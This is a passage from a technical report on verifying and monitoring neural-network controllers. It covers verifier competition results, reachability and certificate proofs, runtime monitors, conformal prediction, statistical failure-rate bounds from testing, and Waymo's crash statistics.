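A slope of 0 gives a loose upper bound of 2, while a slope of 1 gives the exact upper bound of 1. For the lower bound, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2 on this range, so y is at least (x + 1)/2, which is never negative. Well-chosen lines therefore give the true range, 0 to 1, without any splits. In a large network, the tool passes such lines through each layer and adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds.

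If the bound is still too loose, the tool divides the problem into parts and tries again on each one, a method called branch and bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a leading tool that can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. Large regions often need only a rough bound, so most of the computation goes to the few regions where the output comes close to its limit.

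The verification tool returns "true", "false" or, if it runs out of time, "unknown" (*Toward AI Trustworthiness*, 2026). If the result is "unknown", an assurer has to treat the property as unproved, even if the network passed every test.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools entered the main track, which had 3,373 problems. The networks ranged in size from 100 parameters to 138 million, and the average time limit per problem ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes across benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.

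| Network's task | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved by the winner | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising a simulated drone | 275 | Under 30 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Setting power-grid generators | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 min | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
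| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. PyRAT, which came third, solved 15 of the 18 problems on the largest network but only 8 of the 80 on the drone network, which has 275 parameters. Some of the properties for the largest network concerned changes to a single pixel, whereas the drone's properties covered whole regions of its possible states. The winner solved 94% of all the problems, but that figure also depends on the mix. Nearly a third of the problems came from one benchmark with a small text classifier, and the winner solved all of those. It solved 91% of the rest.

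Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect, including the winner, which had one. Incorrect answers include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, for example, had 955 incorrect answers, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexamples. For an assurer, a false proof is far more dangerous than a bad counterexample because it could put an unsafe controller into service, rather than just waste an engineer's time.

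False proofs are also harder to catch. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require tools to supply proofs that another program can check. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the small-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. These results may be correct. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases where one was easy to find. Until checkable proofs are routine, it makes sense to run two independently written verifiers on a safety-critical property.

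### From one command to many

Each command changes the controller's next input, so a proof about one command does not show that the machine stays safe. Reachability analysis covers the whole control loop. Starting from a set of possible states, the tool bounds all the commands the network could give, then all the states those commands could lead to, and repeats this for each control step. If no forbidden state falls within these bounds, the machine is safe for the steps analyzed.

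However, the enclosures tend to grow. Suppose a controller measures how far a tank's level is from its target and corrects half the error at each step. If the error e starts between −1 and 1 metre, it is within about a millimetre of zero after ten steps. But suppose the tool records only the range of e and the range of the correction, u = −0.5e. Those ranges, −1 to 1 and −0.5 to 0.5, don't capture the fact that u always opposes e, so the tool computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next error, e + u. After ten steps the computed range extends about 58 metres either side of zero, so the tool cannot prove that the controller works well.

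Better tools preserve much of the link between the state and the command, but small approximation errors still build up. Sasaki and colleagues report a 2026 comparison of four tools on 12 closed-loop problems. In one problem, a spacecraft approaching another must limit its speed according to the distance between them. The simulations looked stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time", and no tool proved the property for the full set of starting states. JuliaReach proved it for half the range of starting speeds.

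Splitting the starting states can help, but it takes more computing time. CROWN-Reach divided a drone problem into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes to prove that the drone would reach its target altitude and stay there for the rest of a five-second flight. CORA took 33 seconds on the same problem, so the choice of tool can matter more than the amount of computing power.

Developers can also train a controller so that it is easier to verify. In a robot navigation problem, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify a network of the same size trained on sets of nearby states.

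All the controllers in this comparison had at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The drone's network gave ten commands a second, so five seconds of flight meant 50 steps. Helix 02's balance network has 10 million parameters and gives 1,000 commands a second, so the same five seconds would take 5,000 steps. These results give little reason to expect a closed-loop proof for such a robot soon.

### Neural certificates

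A certificate can avoid the long chain of steps. It is a function whose properties, once proved, guarantee something about all of the machine's future behaviour. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) gives the Lyapunov function as the classic example. Like a measure of energy, it is positive everywhere except at the target and falls with every step. For the tank, V(e) = e² works. Each step halves the error, so V falls to a quarter of its previous value, and this one line of algebra covers any number of steps. The barrier function in the braking filter is also a certificate. It proves that the car never leaves the safe set.

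Engineers used to design certificate functions by hand. For a complicated machine, they can instead train one network as the controller and another as the certificate. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) explains that a perfect training score shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. A verifier still has to check all the states in between. In the 2026 competition, the best tools found counterexamples for six of the 12 problems in one benchmark on trained safety certificates.

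A verified certificate may not cover the states closest to the target. The decrease in V becomes too small to check reliably there, so the 2026 work excludes a small region around the target. The proof can then show that the machine gets close to its target, but not that it settles exactly on it. That is usually good enough for a tank, though an engineer should check that the excluded region is smaller than the error the process can tolerate.

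### Proofs for a power grid

Grid operators need generator settings that meet demand cheaply without overloading a line or pushing a voltage out of range. Neural networks can learn to predict these settings much faster than conventional software can calculate them. The competition's grid benchmark tests such networks on up to 201 loads. Each problem asks for a proof that, when the loads vary around a known case, any violation of the limits on power balance, line flow, generator output and voltage stays within a stated tolerance. With an average time limit of ten minutes per problem, the winner proved the property for 62 of the 69 problems and found counterexamples for six.

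In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) bounded the worst possible violation on grids of up to 793 buses (connection points). They repeatedly gave the verifier α,β-CROWN a threshold, lowering it when the verifier proved that no violation could exceed it and raising it when the verifier found a counterexample. When the verifier ran out of time, they kept the last bound it had proved. They also penalised large worst-case bounds during training, which cut the worst generator-power violation by at least 55% in one type of network.

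Here, "verified" means only that the proof limits how large a violation can be. In some of these networks, a generator's voltage could exceed its limit by as much as 10% of the nominal voltage, which an operator might well refuse to accept. The result is still more informative than a test on 5,000 sampled cases, which missed the worst violations.

Whether a bound on a controller's worst case is an upper or a lower bound determines what it can justify. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that choose which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. Calculating the worst case exactly takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. The paper's method instead searches for conditions in which the network's choices would cut off the most customer demand, and it guarantees that the true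 worst case is at least as bad as the one it finds. This result can justify rejecting a network but not approving one, because the true worst case could be worse.

All these calculations assume a grid in a steady state. The seconds after a fault are harder to analyse. *Power System CBFs* (2026) cites a reachability analysis that verified a standard 30-bus grid model through such disturbances without simplifying it. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) verifies small grids formally but relies on empirical checks for medium-sized ones, because verifying those formally takes too much computation. Its expectation that the formal guarantee will carry over to the larger grids may be reasonable, but the paper does not prove it.

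### What the proof leaves out

An engineer can state a range of distances and speeds, but nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Most proofs about vision therefore take one photograph and show that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes slightly. They don't show that the network will be right about other photographs.

One competition benchmark concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The benchmark's designers attached a second network that generates the runway view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only views that the second network can generate, so they do not apply to a wet runway at dusk if it never learned to generate one.

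Another benchmark describes the camera's movement directly. The winner proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a robot's camera moves when someone closes a door.

**The process model.** A closed-loop proof depends on equations for the machine, which may be wrong. In the competition's drone problems, a second neural network, trained to approximate the original equations, computes the drone's motion. A proof that relies on this network does not automatically apply to the original equations, let alone to a drone with a chipped propeller.

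Whether a controller passes verification can depend on how often it is modeled as updating its command. In the closed-loop comparison, three tools proved that a controller would bring a pendulum into a safe range within half a second and keep it there. They modeled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled continuous updates and found a starting state from which the same controller failed. Both results can be correct because the modeled systems differ in their update timing. An assurer should therefore check that the update interval in the proof matches the one on the real computer, including any delays.

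Proofs often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. A common 64-bit format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so a computer working from left to right rounds it down to 2⁵³ and gets 0. If it subtracted first, it would get 1. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order from the verifier, so the two can get different results for the same network.

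Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact mathematics. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, a function used in some networks, never decreases in theory but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Tiny numerical differences can also change the verdict near the limits of a property, so the competition's organisers fixed the software version used for judging and did not penalise counterexamples that missed the output limit by up to 0.0001.

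The simplest protection against rounding errors is a margin. If the proof shows that the output stays at least 0.01 inside its limit, and engineers can show that rounding changes it by at most 0.0001, the conclusion still holds on the real chip. Without a margin, they need to verify the deployed code. They also need a separate proof for a quantised version of the network.

### AI-written verifiers and proofs

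AI has already reduced the work needed to build verification tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 main-track problems and, unlike the winner, had no answers marked incorrect. Bak has built verifiers for years and helps to organise the competition, so a team without that expertise might not do as well. Still, AI makes it much easier to build a second, independent verifier.

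Language models can also propose certificates. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a logic solver or Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verifies each one. This suits safety work because the checker rejects bad certificates, so nobody has to trust the language model. A well-chosen certificate can also greatly reduce the computation needed, as V(e) = e² does for the tank.

These advances should reduce the computation needed to verify many controllers, but it still grows exponentially in the hardest cases. Vibecheck left 265 problems unsolved, including 89 of the 200 on the small transformer.

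AI-written proofs help much less with writing the specification. A language model could suggest properties that an engineer has overlooked, such as what the car should do about people who cross outside a crosswalk. But Lean can check only that a proof establishes the stated property, not that the property is the one people need. So the people who did the hazard analysis need to review X and Y themselves, in metres and seconds, before anyone spends computing time on the proof.

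## Detecting when the controller is outside its knowledge

A proof covers only the inputs and assumptions that engineers wrote down. A runtime monitor is a program that can check whether these still apply while the machine is in use. It compares signals from the sensors or the controller with what engineers expect, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. How much it can detect depends on what the controller doesn't know.

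### Kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is random variation, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge. In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of 186 studies of computer-controlled machinery, Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) find this distinction useful but too coarse. For a monitor, it helps to treat hidden states separately from events missing from the model.

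| Kind of uncertainty | Example | What a running system can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Ripples on the petrol make the gauge reading fluctuate | More scatter than usual, but not the error in the next reading |
| Ignorance that more data could reduce | A network has seen few images of people pushing bicycles | Sometimes an unfamiliar input, or disagreement between separately trained networks |
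| Hidden state | A child is standing behind a parked van | Nothing, unless the child's presence changes a sensor reading |
| Event absent from the model | The gauge freezes, but the model assumes it always works | Only an effect on something the monitor checks |

Of the 185 papers that the survey could classify by when uncertainty arises, 91 discussed uncertainty that arises only in operation, and 59 discussed uncertainty in both development and operation. But the survey lists only 33 papers under runtime monitoring and detection.

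### Checking sensors against limits, physics and each other

A range check raises an alarm if a reading is impossible, such as a negative volume. It takes one or two comparisons per reading, but it guarantees only that the reading is possible. The frozen gauge at Buncefield would have passed, because it showed a plausible level all night.

Comparing the gauge reading with a simple physical model would have exposed the fault. If petrol arrives at 10,000 litres a minute, the reading should rise by 100,000 litres in ten minutes. If the flow meter is accurate to 1% and the gauge to 5,000 litres, their figures for the ten-minute rise can differ by at most 1,000 + 2 × 5,000 = 11,000 litres when both are working. An alarm set at that limit would have sounded within three minutes of the gauge freezing, more than two hours before the petrol reached the vents.

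This check needs very little computing, and its guarantee is only as reliable as the stated accuracies. It fails if a second, unmetered pipe feeds the tank. It could also miss a frozen gauge at a tenth of the flow, because the tank would then gain only 10,000 litres in ten minutes. A longer comparison period would make the frozen gauge detectable but delay the alarm.

Redundant sensing requires more additional hardware than additional computation. If two gauges disagree, at least one is wrong, and a third lets the system reject a single faulty reading by majority vote. Agreement is weak evidence that the readings are correct if the same deposit can block all three gauges. Redundant sensors also cannot reveal a mistake in interpreting good readings. In Tempe, Uber's sensors tracked the woman steadily while the software kept reclassifying her.

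### Ensembles and out-of-distribution detectors

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. The networks tend to agree on inputs like their training data and to differ elsewhere, so disagreement can serve as a warning. This warning can fail because networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Each added network also requires more computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) limits the computation by comparing the robot's controller with just one other independently trained model. The controllers it monitors need this check because changing the camera view cut their success rate from 79% to 34%.

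An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses random network distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights, using data from successful runs. The two networks' outputs differ more on unfamiliar inputs, so the gap between them measures novelty. This takes little computation because it reuses features that the controller has already extracted from the image.

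Novel inputs don't always lead to failure, though, and failures can follow familiar inputs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five such detectors on a robot foundation model. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, ranged from 0.54 to 0.70. Guessing would score 0.5. On a real robot, one detector scored 0.78 on familiar kitchen tasks and 0.63 on new ones. A robot can also fail through a series of small errors (*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, 2026), so checking each input separately may not be enough.

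### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses data to set a limit on a model's errors, or a threshold for an alarm. It works with any model, however bad, although a bad model gets a uselessly wide limit. Suppose a vision network measures the distance to a pedestrian, and the braking filter needs an allowance for its errors. Engineers would follow these steps:

1. Collect n calibration cases that the network did not see in training, and measure the true distances.
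2. Give each case a score, here the number of metres by which the network overestimated the distance.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a permitted error α and take the score in position p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up".
5. In use, subtract that score from every distance the network reports.

With 99 cases and α = 5%, p is 95. If the 95th smallest overestimate is 0.8 metres, the filter treats a reported distance of 20 metres as 19.2 metres. The true distance will be at least the adjusted distance in 95% of new cases, on average.

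This guarantee requires the scores, including the new one, to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. Independent cases from the same conditions meet this requirement. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

If p is greater than n, the data contains no score large enough to use, and Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, set the bound to infinity. A finite bound therefore needs (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

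n ≥ 1/α − 1

A permitted error rate of 1% requires at least 99 cases, and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. Collecting these cases is much harder than the computation, which is trivial because engineers sort the scores beforehand and the machine only has to subtract a number.

The meaning of an error rate also depends on what counts as a case. If each camera frame is a case and the network processes ten frames a second, a 1% error rate allows 360 errors an hour. Frames from one drive also resemble each other, so they are not independent cases. Engineers can instead treat each trip as a case and score it by its worst moment. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this with the smallest safety margin in each run. But a one-in-a-million conformal bound would then need 999,999 recorded trips.

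### Average coverage and distribution shift

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage, the share of cases in which the bound holds, only on average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) illustrates the problem with two groups, which could be a car's trips by day and by night. If 90% of trips are by day, a bound that always holds by day and never at night has 90% coverage. A useful guarantee for every case is impossible in general. Engineers who recognise that night driving is different can calibrate day and night separately, but each then needs its own 99 calibration cases for a 1% error rate.

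The average also includes every calibration set that engineers might have collected, and the one they did collect may give below-average coverage. With 99 cases and a permitted error of 1%, there is a 37% chance that the true coverage is below 99%, and a 5% chance that it is below 97%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that this is a particular problem in safety-critical work, where data can be scarce. To be 95% sure of at least 99% coverage, engineers need 299 cases and must use the largest score as the bound.

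Distribution shift weakens the guarantee further. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that average coverage is still at least

1 − α − ρ

if the new conditions are within a total variation distance ρ of the old ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any event. Suppose 5% of trips are now in snow, the calibration data contained no snow, and the other trips are unchanged. Then ρ is 0.05, and a 99% guarantee falls to 94%. A one-in-a-million guarantee becomes practically worthless.

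Engineers can widen the bound to allow for a shift of a stated size between calibration and deployment conditions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses this approach, with a safety override that takes over if the worst case within the widened bound would break a requirement. The assumed size of the shift needs evidence, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the shift is hard to evaluate in practice, especially for data with many dimensions, such as camera images.

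The controller can cause the shift itself. If the car brakes earlier because of the new allowance, it will meet pedestrians at different speeds and distances from those in the calibration data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating a controller's safety margins can invalidate the guarantee for this reason. Adaptive methods adjust the bound after they observe errors, which helps little if the error was a collision. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) finds that these methods generally provide no probabilistic guarantee for control.

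### False alarms and missed dangers

Suppose a monitor checks a machine ten times a second and wrongly raises an alarm on one check in 1,000. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it raises 36 false alarms. If every alarm stops the machine for a minute, the machine will run for an average of 100 seconds between stops and stand still for more than a third of the time. If real danger arises once in 1,000 hours, there will be 36,000 false alarms for each real one. Reducing false alarms to one in 1,000 hours would require an error rate of one in 36 million checks.

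Waiting for three alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If errors on successive checks were independent, there would be about one false alarm in 28,000 hours. But low sun that causes an error on one check will probably cause one on the next, so the real improvement is likely to be much smaller. Waiting also delays a genuine alarm by at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 2 metres.

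A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more dangers. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, measured this trade-off on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. Their monitor is a small network that reads the messages between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software, and estimates whether the car will crash within three seconds. They set one threshold to give false alarms on 5% of safe frames and another to give them on 1%. For whole runs, their percentages work out as follows, counting an alarm at any point in the run:

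| | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Highway: crashes with an alarm | 25 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Highway: safe runs with an alarm | 42 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Intersection: crashes with an alarm | 98 of 99 | 64 of 99 |
| Intersection: safe runs with an alarm | 26 of 33 | 4 of 33 |

At the 5% threshold, the monitor would have interrupted most of the safe runs, because it checks 20 frames a second and so has many chances to raise a false alarm in each run. At the intersection, the 1% threshold nearly eliminated these interruptions, but the monitor then missed more than a third of the crashes. The simulated traffic was also unusually dangerous, so a smaller share of the alarms would be genuine on ordinary roads.

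The monitor was still better than the alternatives. At the 5% threshold, its median warning came 4.2 seconds before a crash on the highway and 2.8 seconds before one at the intersection, and each check took 2.49 ms. A conventional rule based on the time left before a collision gave 1.1 seconds of warning at the intersection and detected none of the dangerous frames on the highway. Cheng and colleagues then spent six more hours simulating situations chosen to expose the monitor's mistakes, and retrained it on the results. This raised the share of dangerous frames it detected from 49% to 56% on the highway and from 65% to 75% at the intersection.

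### Detectors on robots and drones

Römer and colleagues combine their novelty score with a measure of how scattered the robot's possible next actions are, and raise an alarm only if both are high. Across five simulated and real tasks, the best version caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. Raising an alarm when either measure was high caught practically every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

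The monitor's conformal guarantee limits only false alarms on successful runs in familiar conditions. It cannot limit missed failures, because the calibration data contains no failures. The best version used a type of threshold that the guarantee does not cover. With a covered threshold, the monitor flagged 16% of successful runs but caught only 72% of failures. The two real tasks had only ten calibration runs each, which by the formula above cannot support a false-alarm limit below one in 11.

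*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports tests of a monitor that reads a real robot's internal network signals. On a task with a stove, the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts. On a task with two cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures, including all six on the second cup. It missed all four on the first cup because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

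A monitor can also score very well in a comparison and still be impractical. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of a robot foundation model in simulation, using runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. The classifier ranked moments just before a failure above other moments 97% of the time. But the test reused the tasks and starting positions from training, and the figure fell to 69% when the camera image shifted instead. On undisturbed images, the monitor raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run. Some may have been justified, since the robot succeeded in only 57% of these runs, but an operator would soon tire of them. Mahato and Ren also measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly, which requires no access to the network's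 internals, but this signal did no better than chance.

Khan and colleagues describe a drone monitor, based on more than 5,000 simulated flights, that can predict an unsafe state up to 50 seconds ahead. A safety argument would need the shortest warning time rather than the longest, and the share of unsafe states that the monitor fails to predict.

### Approving commands when part of the state is hidden

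No monitor can detect something that leaves all its readings unchanged. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for any check that approves or blocks a controller's commands, such as a safety filter. Suppose a car is approaching a parked van, and a command to keep its speed is safe if nobody is behind the van but dangerous if a child is there. Then

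α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the highest permitted chance of approving an unsafe command when the child is there, β is the chance of blocking the command when nobody is there, and δ is the total variation distance between the sensor readings in the two situations. If the readings are identical, δ is zero, and a check that may approve 1% of commands when the child is there must block at least 99% of them when the road is clear. If another sensor raised δ to 0.9, a check with the same 1% limit could block as few as 9% of commands when the road is clear.

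Where sensors may not be able to show whether a child is behind a van, designers can rule out the danger beforehand, perhaps with a fence along the pavement. Otherwise, the controller can choose a command that is safe whether or not a child is there. For example, a car with a 300 ms delay and 5 m/s² of braking can stop from 5 m/s in 4 metres, so it can pass the van at that speed if a child would come into view at least 4 metres ahead. If no such command exists, the system has to use its fallback.

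Wan and colleagues also identify a weakness in checking commands one at a time. Many learned planners propose another command when the check rejects one, so repeated attempts can get an unsafe command approved even if the planner wasn't designed to defeat the check. If the check wrongly approves 5% of unsafe commands and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 40% over ten unsafe proposals and 92% over 50.

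One remedy is to calculate the set of commands that are safe in every state the sensors cannot rule out, and to accept only those. Retrying rejected commands then gives the planner no advantage. The statistical risk lies in the estimate of the machine's state, because the ranges for all its quantities must be right at the same time. Thirteen separate 95% ranges with independent errors would all contain the true values only 51% of the time.

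With such a set, and a fallback that engineers have verified separately, an owner could replace the planner without repeating the safety argument. This result is mathematical and has not been tested on a machine. It also requires the state estimate to be valid whichever planner is running. A conformal bound calibrated with one planner may not meet that condition, so an owner who relies on such a bound should collect new calibration data before installing the next planner.

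## Estimating failure rates from tests, simulation and service

The owner of a controller with proofs and a good monitor may still not know how often it fails dangerously. The obvious way to find out is to run it and count the failures. If there are none, either the controller is very safe or the test was too short. A simple formula gives the failure rate the owner can claim after a test with no failures.

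### The zero-failure bound

Suppose dangerous failures happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for N hours without one is e^(−λN). The higher the rate, the luckier a failure-free run would be. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

An owner who wants to support a target therefore needs about three times as many failure-free hours as the target allows per failure.

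| Target | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The AI on ENEOS's distillation column has run for about 35,000 hours. If none of its failures in that time was dangerous, the upper limit on its dangerous failure rate, at 95% confidence, is one in about 11,700 hours. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 hours would take about another 30 years of operation on that column without a dangerous failure.

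For a protection system that acts on demand, N is the number of demands, not hours. Auto GCAS recovered its test aircraft 1,670 times without a failure. This supports a claimed failure rate of at most one in about 560 recoveries, provided the tests resembled real emergencies.

A single failure raises the limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the required test time rises from 300,000 to 474,000 hours. Even a controller with a third of the target failure rate has only a 37% chance of completing the 300,000-hour test without a failure.

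The formula also assumes that the test conditions match those in service and that somebody notices every failure. A hundred outdoor robots could collect 300,000 hours between May and August without encountering ice. Because they would run the same software, one unusual situation could make many of them fail on the same day, so their hours would not be independent.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

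Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The target is therefore less extreme than it sounds, but it is hard to show that software meets it.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A tester with one unit would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 units, the wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten units.

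Developers can fit a curve to the failure rate as they remove bugs and predict when a program will meet the requirement, but reaching that point may take impractically long. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage and on fewer than 0.1% after five more bugs were removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs were removed. But finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would almost never fail.

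Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so testers then spend most of their time waiting for rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which could be arbitrarily worse than the one it fixed.

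They concluded that no available method, or combination of methods, could validate such extreme targets for complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 functions but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. A continuous SIL 4 function would need 300 million failure-free hours.

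Measurement is still useful at modest targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A fleet can run for enough hours to test a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, so fleet owners should collect the data.

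### Miles without a death

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the US traffic death rate in 2018 as 1.13 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 265 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.5 billion miles at the 2018 rate.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used calculations of this kind for the research organisation RAND and found that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing test fleets would have taken tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

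Crashes of any kind are much more common, so estimating their rate takes far fewer miles. Another safety engineer read RAND's graph as showing that comparing crash rates would take about a million miles. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must encounter the same range of conditions, at the same frequency, as the human drivers.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's *Safety Impact*, a page of crash statistics updated every quarter. Three months earlier, Waymo had reported 220.6 million. At that pace, the fleet covers 1.3 million miles in less than three days.

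Kalra and Paddock were still right that test driving could not demonstrate safety before release. Waymo collected most of these miles after release, by carrying the public, so the decision to remove the driver had to rest on other evidence.

### Waymo's crash record

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is the most useful independent comparison. Operators of driverless vehicles must report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read every report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They excluded 78% of the crashes in their sample as too minor and compared the rest with police records from the same areas and years.

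| Source and period | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles to 2024 | Crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, same miles | Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
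| Waymo, same miles | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Waymo, same miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals for Waymo's own figures can be calculated from its crash counts if the human rates are exact. They show how far chance could have affected the result, but not whether the comparison is fair.

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers covers 56.7 million miles and uses the same methods. Insurance claims, which don't rely on police reports, show a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of new cars with modern safety aids.

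When researchers divide crash data by type, each type may have too few crashes for a precise estimate. In the IIHS sample, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice, a rate 91% below the human rate. They had three crashes with cyclists, and the interval for that rate runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times the human rate. That sample alone gives almost no evidence about whether Waymo's cars crash with cyclists more or less often than human drivers do. Waymo's larger data set has nine injury crashes with cyclists where its human benchmark predicts 65, so the question now looks much closer to settled.

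These results apply to one company. Other operators publish few or no mileage figures, so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates.

### Disputes over the human baseline

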